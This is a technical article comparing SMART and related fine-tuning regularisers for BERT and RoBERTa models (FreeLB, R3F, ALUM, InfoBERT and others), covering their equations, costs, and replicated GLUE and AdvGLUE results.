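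The method needs no true labels, so it can also learn from unlabelled data, which produced some of its most striking results. In *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), a network trained on 60,000 labelled images of handwritten digits misclassified 1.11% of the test set. Smoothing with random noise reduced this to 0.84%, and virtual adversarial training reduced it to 0.64%. With only 100 labels and the remaining images unlabelled, the error rates were 6.81% for random noise and 1.36% for virtual adversarial training. SMART applies its penalty only to the labelled training examples, so it doesn't use unlabelled data in this way.

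The hard part is finding the worst nearby point, because a search that follows the gradient can't start at the unchanged input. The gradient gives the direction in which the divergence grows fastest, but the divergence at the unchanged input is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and gives no direction.

Miyato and colleagues therefore start from a small random displacement $d$. Close to the input, the divergence for a displacement $r$ is approximately

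$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sensitive the output is in each direction. The gradient at $d$ is then about $Hd$, which leans towards the most sensitive directions. Take an invented case with two directions, one with a sensitivity of 100 and the other with a sensitivity of 1. A start of (1, 1) favours neither, but its gradient is (100, 1), which points almost entirely along the sensitive one. Repeating the calculation would improve the direction further. In the image experiments, one round was enough.

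Words can't change by small amounts, so Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied the method to word embeddings instead in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed spread, because otherwise a model could make any small change irrelevant by making its embeddings very large. On IMDb film reviews, virtual adversarial training reduced the error rate of an older kind of network from 7.39% to 5.91%.

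Miyato and colleagues also no longer offered the method as a defence, one of its original purposes, because a shifted embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embeddings. They recommended it only as a regulariser, a way to make a classifier generalise better. SMART shifts embeddings in the same way, so any protection it gives against reworded text is a side effect. A recent overview, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly describes regularisers in general as usually needing less computation than adversarial training but sometimes giving less protection against targeted attacks.

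SMART differs from virtual adversarial training in a few details, using both directions of the KL divergence instead of one and limiting the perturbation to a box instead of a round ball. Jiang and colleagues believed they were the first to use such a penalty for fine-tuning pretrained language models.

### One training step

SMART trains on batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples, for at most six passes through the data. For each batch, the procedure is:

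1. Run the model on the batch as usual, to get its predictions and the task loss.
2. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every number in the embeddings.
3. Run the model on the noisy embeddings and measure the divergence from the predictions in step 1. Compute the gradient of that divergence with respect to the embeddings, leaving the weights as they are.
4. Divide the gradient by its largest entry, multiply it by a step size of 0.001 and add it to the noisy embeddings. Then move any number that is more than 0.00001 from its original value back to that limit. This last operation is the projection onto the ball.
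5. Run the model on the result. The divergence from the predictions in step 1 is the smoothness penalty.
6. Multiply the penalty by 1, 3 or 5, add the task loss and the proximal term described below, and update the weights to reduce the total.

The published settings go through steps 3 and 4 once per batch. More rounds brought a minor improvement at a higher cost.

The projection has a large effect because the step size is 100 times the radius of the box. Suppose one number in the embeddings starts 0.000004 above its original value, and its entry in the scaled gradient is −0.3. The step takes it to 0.000296 below the original value, and the projection brings it back to 0.00001 below. Any number whose gradient is more than a few per cent of the largest one also ends up at the edge of the box. For most of the numbers, the result therefore depends on the gradient's sign and hardly at all on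 its size.

In step 4, the publicly released code instead adds the scaled gradient to the noise and then divides the sum by its largest entry. If the gradient is tiny compared with the noise, the result is little more than rescaled random noise, so experiments that use this code may not be testing the search that the paper describes. This may partly explain why *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) matched SMART's results using plain noise instead of the search.

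The exact settings seem to matter little within a fairly wide range. Jiang and colleagues saw only slight differences for penalty weights between 1 and 10 and for radii between 0.00001 and 0.0001. The penalty was too strong with a weight of 100 or a radius of 0.001, and too weak with a weight of 0.1 or a radius of 0.000001.

### The Bregman proximal term

SMART's other component limits how far each update can move the model's predictions. The ideal update would be

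$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{F}(\theta) + \mu\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, f(x_i;\tilde{\theta}_t)\big)$$

where $\tilde{\theta}_t$ is a running average of the weights so far and $\mu$, which the paper sets to 1, is the strength of the brake. In practice, SMART takes a single optimiser step towards this minimum and then moves on to the next batch.

The proximal term uses the same symmetrised KL divergence as the smoothness penalty, but it compares the predictions of two sets of weights on one input, rather than one set of weights on two inputs. The term depends on how much the predictions change, so a large change in the weights adds no penalty if the predictions stay the same, while a small change that disrupts them adds a large one. "Bregman" refers to the family of distance measures to which this divergence belongs.

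The running average follows

$$\tilde{\theta}_t = (1-\beta)\,\theta_t + \beta\,\tilde{\theta}_{t-1}$$

with $\beta$ at 0.99 for the first tenth of training and 0.999 after that. New weights therefore make up 1% of the average at each update at first, and later only 0.1%.

The average changes slowly, so the term has a different effect on small and large datasets. Six passes through RTE's 2,500 examples, in batches of 16, take about 940 updates, and the starting weights still make up about a sixth of the average at the end. The term therefore holds the model near its pretrained state throughout training on RTE, which fits the stated aim of keeping what the model learned in pretraining. Six passes through MNLI take about 147,000 updates, and the starting weights disappear from the average early on, so the term mostly smooths the path of training.

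### What the extra steps cost

Ordinary fine-tuning uses one forward pass per batch to get predictions and one backward pass to get the gradient. SMART adds forward passes on the noisy embeddings, on the final shifted embeddings, and on the original text with the averaged weights. Jiang and colleagues count three extra forward passes and three extra backward passes, and report that training takes about three times as long and uses about twice the memory.

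Other estimates are lower. Aghajanyan and colleagues count one extra forward pass and one extra backward pass, which would double the computation. In *Multi-Layer Random Perturbation Training for Improving Model Generalization*, Pereira, Taya and Kobayashi (2021) timed BERT-base on eight GLUE tasks. SMART took 110.9 minutes on average, compared with 69.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. The times were 4 and 2.5 minutes on RTE, and 102 and 40 minutes on QNLI. Their formula for SMART includes the smoothness penalty but not the proximal term, and omitting that term saves a forward pass.

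For most small models, computing time is unlikely to determine whether to use SMART. Even on MNLI, the largest of the tasks, fine-tuning with SMART took Pereira and colleagues about six hours on a single graphics processor.

### Results on GLUE

Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on BERT-base and RoBERTa-large. They also removed each component in turn from the BERT version. The table shows BERT-base's development-set scores in percent, using accuracy for four tasks and F1 for MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset.

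| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Smoothness penalty only | Proximal term only | Both (SMART) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.4 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| MRPC | 89.0 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |

The gains are uneven across these five tasks. RTE rises by 7.7 points and SST-2 by 0.1. RoBERTa-large shows the same pattern, with RTE going from 86.6% to 92.0% and SST-2 from 96.4% to 96.9%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to training set size, arguing that overfitting is worse on RTE and MRPC, which have only a few thousand examples each, so SMART has more to correct.

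They also conclude that the two components complement each other, but the table only weakly supports this. On RTE, the penalty alone produces the full 7.7-point gain, and the proximal term alone produces 7.3 points. If each fixed a separate problem, the gains should add up, and they don't. It seems more likely that ordinary fine-tuning was unstable on RTE and either change was enough to stabilize it. On MNLI, where the baseline is less likely to be unstable, the penalty accounts for most of the gain, and adding the proximal term contributes only 0.2 points.

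For RTE, more data helped more than either component. MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained on several GLUE tasks together before fine-tuning on one, scored 79.1% on RTE without SMART and 81.2% with it. The extra tasks include MNLI, which has many entailment examples. The extra data also helped more than SMART in a test with only 549 training examples from SNLI, where BERT scored 52.5%, MT-DNN 82.1%, and MT-DNN with SMART 82.7%.

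The MNLI results provide very little evidence about robustness to distribution shift, although Jiang and colleagues also saw signs of it there. On the development data, BERT with SMART scored 85.6% on text from the same genres as the training set and 86.0% on text from different genres. BERT without SMART was already almost level, at 84.5% and 84.4%. On the test data, RoBERTa with SMART scored 91.0% on the same genres and 90.8% on different ones. The differences between genres are small, and they change direction between the two samples.

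### Does the large RTE gain hold up?

The RTE development set has 276 examples, so the 7.7-point gain amounts to about 21 more correct answers. This gain needs to be replicated because the set is small and fine-tuning is known to be unstable. Pereira and colleagues ran both methods again on BERT-base and averaged five runs of each. The table compares their development scores with the original ones. CoLA tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical, and its score is a correlation multiplied by 100.

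| Task | Original: ordinary | Original: SMART | Rerun: ordinary | Rerun: SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 63.5 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 70.8 |
| CoLA | 54.7 | 59.1 | 58.3 | 58.6 |
| MRPC (F1) | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| QQP | 90.9 | 91.5 | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.4 | 92.8 |

For the three small datasets at the top, the two sets of SMART scores are within a point of each other. Ordinary BERT scored higher in the rerun, by 5.8 points on RTE, 3.6 on CoLA and 1.7 on MRPC, which removed most of SMART's advantage. On the RTE test set, which has about 3,000 examples, SMART scored 68.4% and ordinary BERT 67.9%.

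The gains on the four larger datasets were already modest and held up better, at 0.4 to 0.6 points. The rerun therefore gives weaker support for the original paper's conclusion that SMART helps most where data is scarce. RTE still has the largest gain, at 1.5 points, but CoLA gains only 0.3 and MRPC loses 0.2. The rerun may understate SMART's benefit somewhat because it left out the proximal term and fixed the penalty weight at 1, but in the original ablation the penalty alone was enough for the full RTE gain.

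In the rerun, SMART raised the average GLUE test score from 81.1 to 81.6. This gain of about half a point, with a small loss on MRPC, is a believable estimate of the penalty's effect on BERT-base on ordinary test data. *BERTer* (2024), which also used mainly the smoothness penalty, tested it on three tasks, found that accuracy improved only on paraphrase detection, and kept it for that task alone.

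A model could still become more robust without gaining much on GLUE, because most of GLUE's test data comes from the same sources as its training data. Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on one adversarial benchmark, ANLI, where it also improved on RoBERTa.

### Did SMART beat a model thirty times its size?

*SMART* claims in its abstract to get better GLUE results than T5. T5 is a Google model with 11 billion parameters, and was the largest pretrained language model that Jiang and colleagues knew of. If RoBERTa, with 356 million parameters by their count, had beaten T5 through better fine-tuning alone, it would be strong evidence that small models can make up for their size.

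Whether the claim holds depends on which of two SMART entries one looks at. The table shows the GLUE test results as of December 5, 2019. Where GLUE uses two measures for a task, the table gives their average. In STS-B, a model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, and in WNLI, it identifies what a pronoun refers to.

| Task | SMART, single RoBERTa | SMART with multi-task training, mixed entry | T5, 11 billion |
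|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 65.1 | 69.5 | 70.8 |
| SST-2 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| MRPC | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| QQP | 82.1 | 82.1 | 82.5 |
| MNLI | 90.9 | 90.9 | 91.9 |
| QNLI | 95.4 | 99.2 | 96.7 |
| RTE | 87.9 | 89.7 | 92.5 |
| WNLI | 91.8 | 94.5 | 93.2 |
| **Average** | **88.4** | **89.9** | **89.7** |

The single model scored 1.3 points below T5. It scored higher on three tasks and lower on six, including all four inference tasks (MNLI, QNLI, RTE and WNLI). The entry that beat T5 combined SMART with multi-task training and extra generated data, and it mixed results from single models and ensembles (groups of models that vote on each answer). The leaderboard's figure of 356 million parameters for this entry counts only one member of an ensemble.

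Even the mixed entry's 0.2-point lead comes entirely from QNLI. Without that task, T5 would lead 88.9 to 88.7. The two QNLI scores are probably not comparable. According to a note to the results, the single SMART model classified each question-sentence pair separately. Many leaderboard entries at the time instead ranked several candidate sentences for the same question, which is easier, and the ensembles in Jiang and colleagues' comparison all score around 99%. If the mixed entry had scored 95.4% on QNLI, like the single model, its average would have been 89.4.

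T5's score also went up. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports a GLUE average of 90.3 for the 11-billion-parameter model. In those results, T5 matches the single SMART model on SST-2 and beats it on STS-B, so SMART leads only on MRPC.

The same paper also reports GLUE scores for smaller versions of T5, which are a fairer comparison for the small model. T5 averages 86.4 with 770 million parameters and 88.5 with about 3 billion. A single RoBERTa model fine-tuned with SMART averages 88.4, about the same as the T5 model eight times its size.

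It is harder to say how much of that is due to SMART, because the comparison has no test score for a single RoBERTa model with ordinary fine-tuning. An ensemble of ordinary RoBERTa models had already reached 88.5, helped by a score of 98.9% on QNLI, so RoBERTa's pretraining probably accounts for most of the result.

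## How do other fine-tuning regularisers differ from SMART?

Around the time of SMART, several groups published other ways to make a model more stable. Most of them also shift the embeddings slightly during training. They differ in how they choose the shift, what they penalise at the shifted point and how much compute they need.

### FreeLB trains on the correct label

SMART keeps the ordinary task loss and adds a penalty for unstable predictions. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, instead train the model to give the correct label at several shifted points:

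$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\; \max_{\delta_t \in \mathcal{I}_t}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta_t;\theta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ stands for the text's embeddings, $y$ for its label and $\ell$ for the task loss. $\delta_t$ is the shift after $t$ steps of searching, and $\mathcal{I}_t$ is the set of shifts that the search can reach in $t$ steps without going further than $\epsilon$ from the original. For each batch, the procedure is:

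1. Add a small random shift to the embeddings.
2. Run the model forward and backward. The backward pass gives one gradient for the weights and one for the embeddings.
3. Save the weight gradient. Use the embedding gradient to move the shift in the direction that most raises the loss, and pull it back if it has gone beyond $\epsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $K$ saved gradients, then update the weights once with their average.

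Like FreeLB, older adversarial training runs a backward pass at each of its $K$ search steps, but it discards the weight gradients from all but the last point. FreeLB uses all of them with almost no extra computation, as if the batch were $K$ times larger.

Fine-tuning normally uses dropout, which switches off a random tenth or so of the network's units on each pass. If different units were off at each search step, each step would use a slightly different network, so FreeLB keeps the same units off for the whole batch. With RoBERTa-large, this raised the CoLA score from 69.3 to 71.1, compared with 67.6 for ordinary fine-tuning.

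FreeLB also searches much further from the original embeddings than SMART. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026), which still uses FreeLB as a baseline, gives FreeLB's settings as three steps and a radius of 0.15 to 0.6, depending on the dataset. SMART lets each number in the embeddings change by at most 0.00001. For a text of 30 word pieces with 1,024 numbers each, that allows a straight-line distance of at most about 0.0018, so FreeLB can move roughly 85 to 340 times as far.

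On GLUE's development sets, FreeLB raised RoBERTa-large's median score over five runs by 2.5 points on RTE and 0.2 on SST-2. It also made the model more stable in embedding space. On CoLA, the largest rise in loss that Zhu and colleagues could find near a typical example was 0.0006 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.0001 after FreeLB, and 0.0128 after the older kind of adversarial training, which made the model much less stable.

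### What happens to a mislabelled example

Suppose someone has mistakenly labelled the review "A film with charm to spare" as negative, and the model gives it a 90% chance of being positive. The loss on the wrong label is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.30. FreeLB searches for nearby points where this loss is higher, which are points where the model is more confident that the review is positive. If it finds one at 95%, the loss there is $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.00. FreeLB uses the wrong label at every point it visits, so training pushes the model towards "negative" at that point too.

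When a training example is mislabelled, SMART uses the wrong label only in the task loss on the unshifted text. It searches for the shift that most changes the model's output. *RanAT4BIE* (2025), a paper on extracting information from biomedical text, also notes this difference. The penalty for a move from 90% to 95% is 0.037, whatever the label. This protection is limited, because if the model eventually learns the wrong label, the smoothness penalty will spread the wrong answer to neighbouring points.

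### R3F and R4F use random noise

Aghajanyan and colleagues removed the search altogether. Their method, R3F, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \ell_s\big(f(x;\theta),\, f(x+z;\theta)\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\ \text{ or }\ z \sim \mathcal{U}(-\sigma,\sigma)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the task loss, $\ell_s$ is the same symmetrised KL divergence that SMART uses, $z$ is random noise with $\sigma$ at 0.00001, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0.1 and 5. R4F adds a constraint on the classification layer $g$, $\mathrm{Lip}(g) \le 1$, so that the layer can't magnify a difference between two texts' final vectors. Training enforces this by dividing the layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector.

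The table shows the GLUE development scores that they compare for RoBERTa-large.

| Task | Ordinary | FreeLB | SMART | R3F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| RTE | 86.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 88.5 |
| CoLA | 68.0 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 97.0 |

R3F is level with SMART on every task except RTE, where SMART leads by 3.5 points, or about ten answers. The comparison slightly favours R3F, because its scores are the best of ten runs and FreeLB's are medians of five. By the median of ten runs, R3F is slightly ahead of SMART on MNLI (91.1 to 90.9) and slightly behind on SST-2 (96.2 to 96.6). R4F was no better overall and lost a point on MNLI. Better ordinary fine-tuning also closes part of the gap. With longer training and a corrected optimiser, RoBERTa reached 96.9 on SST-2 without a regulariser.

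R3F is also meant to stop fine-tuning from destroying general knowledge the model gained in pretraining. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained only a new classification layer for each of six other tasks. Either R3F or R4F did best on every task, and ordinary fine-tuning did worst.

The GLUE scores of R3F, FreeLB and SMART are best described as a tie, but *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) left FreeLB and SMART out of its comparisons on the grounds that R3F had outperformed both.

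### ALUM moves the penalty into pretraining

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, apply nearly the same penalty as SMART, but start in pretraining. Their method, ALUM, minimises

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell\big(f(x;\theta),\, y\big) + \alpha \max_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, f(x;\theta)\big)\right]$$

ALUM uses SMART's search, with one step and the same tiny radius, but drops the proximal term. In pretraining, $y$ is the hidden word the model has to predict. The weight $\alpha$ is 10 in pretraining and 1 in fine-tuning.

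Liu and colleagues found that penalising disagreement with the model's own prediction worked better than adversarial training on the label, especially where labels might be noisy. In pretraining, a label can be noisy even though nobody made a mistake. In "She poured a cup of ___", the original word may be "tea", but "coffee" is just as good.

The ALUM model was a BERT-base pretrained on Wikipedia for a million steps, with the penalty switched on halfway. Each step with the penalty took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, so the control was an ordinary BERT trained for 1.6 million steps. After the same ordinary fine-tuning, MNLI accuracy was 84.5% for BERT, 85.0% for the control and 85.8% for ALUM. On the ANLI test set, the scores were 47.4%, 47.8% and 50.1%. The extra computing time therefore explains little of the gain on ANLI.

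ALUM also improved RoBERTa-large, whereas more ordinary pretraining did not. ALUM's extra pretraining took a week on 32 GPUs, but only one group has to do it, and everyone else can fine-tune the resulting model as usual. Fine-tuning the ALUM model with SMART raised SNLI test accuracy further, from 93.0% to 93.4%.

### InfoBERT limits what the model keeps about each word

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, start from the observation that most attacks on text swap individual words. A model that keeps less detail about each word should be harder to mislead this way. InfoBERT maximises

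$$I(y;e) \;-\; \beta n \sum_{i} I(w_i;e_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{a \in A} I(e_a;C)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. $w_i$ is the $i$-th of the text's $n$ words, $e_i$ is its embedding, $e$ is all the embeddings together, $y$ is the label and $C$ is the vector for the whole text.

The first term rewards embeddings that predict the label, and in practice it is the ordinary task loss. The second penalises information the embeddings carry about individual words. This mutual information is too hard to compute exactly, so the training code approximates it using squared distances between embeddings. The approximation mainly pulls the embeddings of different words closer together.

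The third term ties the vector for the whole text to a set $A$ of "anchored" words. To pick them, InfoBERT computes how much the loss changes when each word's embedding shifts. It discards the words that change the loss most, which an attacker could exploit, and those that change it least, which are often punctuation or words like "the". For NLI it keeps the words ranked between 50% and 90%. In a sentence about two women playing cards beside a pile of poker chips, the anchored words included "Two" and "playing".

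Wang and colleagues' main comparison is on ANLI. All models below are RoBERTa-large, trained on ANLI's training data along with SNLI, MNLI and FEVER. The scores for SMART and ALUM come from their original papers. The last column is a simple average of the three rounds.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 55.7 |
| FreeLB | 73.3 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 56.9 |
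| SMART | 72.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 57.5 |
| ALUM | 72.3 | 52.1 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| InfoBERT | 73.9 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 75.5 | 51.4 | 49.8 | 58.9 |

The regularisers score within a point of each other, except for InfoBERT combined with FreeLB. ALUM improves on ordinary RoBERTa by about two points. Its paper reports a gain of 7.3 points, but uses a baseline of 49.7%, which is inconsistent with ordinary RoBERTa's scores on the three rounds.

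FreeLB, SMART and ALUM all do slightly worse than ordinary RoBERTa in round 1, and all their gains come from rounds 2 and 3. Those rounds targeted RoBERTa, so some of the gain may come from making different mistakes from RoBERTa rather than fewer mistakes overall.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers used TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, to alter MNLI examples until they fooled ordinary BERT or ordinary RoBERTa, and then tested other models on them. On the examples made to fool RoBERTa, accuracy was 24.9% for ordinary RoBERTa, 49.5% with FreeLB and 50.3% with InfoBERT. On the examples made to fool BERT, the same three models scored 68.1%, 70.3% and 69.8%. The gain over ordinary RoBERTa therefore falls from about 25 points to about 2 when the examples come from attacks on a different model. Attacking each finished model separately would have been a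 better test.

### What the methods cost

| Method | How it shifts the embeddings | What it penalises | Training time, ordinary = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Searches for the worst shift | Disagreement with the unshifted prediction | 1.6 to 3 |
| FreeLB, 3 steps | Searches, and learns from every step | Errors on the correct label | About 3 |
| R3F, R4F | Adds random noise | Disagreement with the unshifted prediction | About 1.3 |
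| ALUM | Searches for the worst shift, in pretraining | Disagreement with the unshifted prediction | 1.5 per pretraining step |
| InfoBERT | Not at all; gradients only rank the words | Information about individual words | About 1.5 to 2 |

The figure for R3F follows from Aghajanyan and colleagues' count of two forward passes and one backward pass, with a backward pass taking as much compute as two forward passes. It is probably too low, because the gradient has to pass back through both the clean and the noisy run, which would bring the figure closer to 2. InfoBERT's figure comes from Wang and colleagues' report that it takes a third to a half less time to train than FreeLB.

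### Adversarial training with few trainable weights

All these methods normally update every weight in the model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and freezes the rest. The best-known version, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + AB$ and trains only the thin matrices $A$ and $B$. For a 768 × 768 matrix in BERT-base, if $A$ is 768 × 12 and $B$ is 12 × 768, LoRA trains 18,432 weights instead of 589,824. BitFit trains only the model's bias terms, and Adapter inserts small trainable layers.

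Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, combine these methods with a simple form of adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y\big), \qquad \delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x;\theta),\, y)\big)$$

Like FreeLB, this method trains on the correct label, but it uses a single search step, which moves every number in the embeddings by $\epsilon = 0.0001$ in whichever direction raises the loss. After three ordinary passes through the data, the model trains only on the shifted embeddings. With LoRA, the method makes each training step take 1.4 times as long and hardly changes memory use.

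The benefit of adversarial training depends heavily on the amount of training data. On Banking77, where a model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types, adversarial training improved BERT-base with LoRA from 36.3% to 43.3% with 5% of the training data, from 66.4% to 72.9% with 10%, and from 91.6% to 91.8% with all of it. With 5% of the data, the choice of which weights to train mattered more than adversarial training, since Adapter scored 58.7% without it.

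The researchers also compared the gains for parameter-efficient and full fine-tuning, using DeBERTa-v3 and a small part of Banking77. The figures are in percentage points, and the last column averages the results for replacing, deleting and swapping words.

| Training method | Gain on clean text | Gain on altered text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 23.6 | 18.2 |
| BitFit | 16.0 | 11.8 |
| Adapter | 13.3 | 8.5 |
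| Full fine-tuning | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training is more focused when it can change only a few weights. But the gains are larger on clean text than on altered text, so the gap between the two scores grew. That looks more like a general improvement in learning than a gain in robustness. Perhaps the ordinary LoRA model was still far from fully trained when training stopped. The comparison gives only gains, not final scores, so it doesn't show whether LoRA with adversarial training catches up with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning is practical for most small models, and the method added less than a point to it.

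### Is the search for the worst shift necessary?

The theoretical case for searching is strong. Cohen and colleagues point out that in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the one that changes the loss most, so random noise hardly affects the loss. For example, a text of 30 word pieces has 30,720 numbers in its embeddings. If each number moves by 0.00001, the effects add up when every move is in the direction that most changes the output, but mostly cancel when the directions are random. By a rough calculation, the output typically changes about 140 times less with random directions. KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so the penalty is nearly 20,000 times smaller.

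R3F uses noise of that size with penalty weights similar to SMART's, so its noise should do almost nothing. Yet it matched SMART on most of GLUE. The most likely explanation is dropout. As *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) notes, dropout turns off different units in R3F's two passes, so the penalty also covers the differences this causes, which are probably far larger than those from the noise. *R-Drop* (2021) improves accuracy with this effect alone, adding no noise to the embeddings. It runs each text through the model twice with different units off and penalises the KL divergence between the two predictions in both directions.

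R3F's results therefore provide little evidence about random noise, but they suggest that any reasonable penalty on inconsistent predictions can produce most of SMART's gains on ordinary test data, even without a search for adversarial perturbations.

The evidence for the search is stronger where dropout is not part of the explanation. On IMDb film reviews, Miyato and colleagues found that every adversarial method beat every method based on random perturbation. The search also seems to help against deliberate attacks. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) compared defences against word substitution under the same conditions, and a FreeLB variant called FreeLB++ did best, even against methods published years after FreeLB. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), FreeLB++ searches a larger region and takes more steps than FreeLB. More searching therefore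 helped here, contrary to what R3F's results would suggest.

*Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022) argues that random noise resembles accidental errors more closely than adversarial noise does. Cohen and colleagues found mixed evidence for this when they compared their method with NEFTune, which adds random noise to the embeddings and trains on the correct label. Their method was 3 to 8 points more accurate on Banking77 questions with one word-level change, but the search made no difference on misspelled words. The table shows accuracy for DeBERTa-v3 with LoRA on BLESS, a test of how two words are related in meaning.

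| Training | Clean | Letter deleted | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| Adversarial shift | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 |
| Random noise (NEFTune) | 89.1 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| Adversarial misspellings | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 |

A missing letter can break a familiar word into several rare pieces, which moves the text much further in embedding space than either kind of noise does. Only training on real misspellings helped. This method lists every possible edit of one kind, such as deleting each letter in turn, and uses the gradient to pick the most harmful one. The table doesn't include a version that picks edits at random, so the gain may come from seeing misspellings rather than from choosing the most harmful ones.

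A system for SemEval-2026, an annual competition in language processing, also used real changes to the text. In the task that Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, entered, a model judges whether an argument is logically valid, however plausible its conclusion sounds. In one part of the task, it must also pick out the relevant premises from among irrelevant ones. The researchers generated each training argument in a simple and a more complicated wording and penalised the KL divergence between the model's two predictions:

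$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{simple}} \,\|\, P_{\text{complex}}\big)$$

With this penalty, the base-size model had a ranking score of 57.53, compared with 45.99 for ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing the penalty with FreeLB and a squared-error version of the same consistency term gave the same score. Both versions also included two terms to reduce bias towards plausible conclusions. Shaikh and colleagues concluded that FreeLB and the KL penalty had similar benefits, and kept the KL penalty for their larger model because it required less computation.

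The tie is weaker evidence than it looks. Both regularised models scored 99.47% and the ordinary one 98.95%, which is consistent with one mistake each for the regularised models and two for the ordinary model on a test set of 190 arguments. That difference of one answer becomes a gap of more than 11 points in the ranking score, because the score divides by a measure of bias that changes quickly when there are almost no errors. FreeLB was also never run without a consistency term, so the search's own contribution is unknown from this result.

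## On which adversarial tasks do the regularisers help?

Wang, Xu and colleagues published AdvGLUE in 2021 and used it to test ordinary models and models trained with SMART, FreeLB or InfoBERT. The table gives RoBERTa-large's scores in percent, with the change from ordinary fine-tuning in brackets. In the averages, MNLI's two halves count as one task, as do QQP's two measures.

| Task | Ordinary | SMART | FreeLB | InfoBERT |
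|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.5 | 50.9 (−7.6) | 61.7 (+3.2) | 47.6 (−10.9) |
| MNLI, same genres | 50.8 | 45.6 (−5.2) | 31.6 (−19.2) | 50.4 (−0.4) |
| MNLI, different genres | 39.6 | 36.1 (−3.6) | 27.6 (−12.0) | 41.3 (+1.6) |
| RTE | 45.4 | 70.4 (+25.0) | 62.2 (+16.8) | 39.5 (−5.9) |
| QNLI | 52.5 | 52.2 (−0.3) | 62.3 (+9.8) | 54.9 (+2.4) |
| QQP, accuracy | 57.1 | 64.2 (+7.1) | 42.2 (−14.9) | 49.3 (−7.8) |
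| QQP, F1 | 41.8 | 44.3 (+2.5) | 31.1 (−10.7) | 35.5 (−6.3) |
| Average | 50.2 | 53.7 (+3.5) | 50.5 (+0.3) | 46.0 (−4.2) |
| Average without RTE | 51.4 | 49.5 (−1.9) | 47.6 (−3.9) | 47.7 (−3.7) |

### RTE carries SMART's average

SMART's average gain of 3.5 points is the mean of five very different changes. In the order SST-2, MNLI, RTE, QNLI, QQP, they are

$$\frac{-7.6 - 4.4 + 25.0 - 0.3 + 4.8}{5} = 3.5$$

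Without RTE, the same sum gives

$$\frac{-7.6 - 4.4 - 0.3 + 4.8}{4} \approx -1.9$$

RTE has only 304 of the benchmark's 4,978 examples, but it makes up a fifth of the average. If every example counts equally, SMART slightly lowers RoBERTa's accuracy, from 51.1% to 49.4%. The percentages correspond to 2,542 correct answers for ordinary RoBERTa and 2,458 with SMART. SMART gained 76 correct answers on RTE and 30 on QQP, but lost 108 on SST-2, 79 on MNLI and 3 on QNLI.

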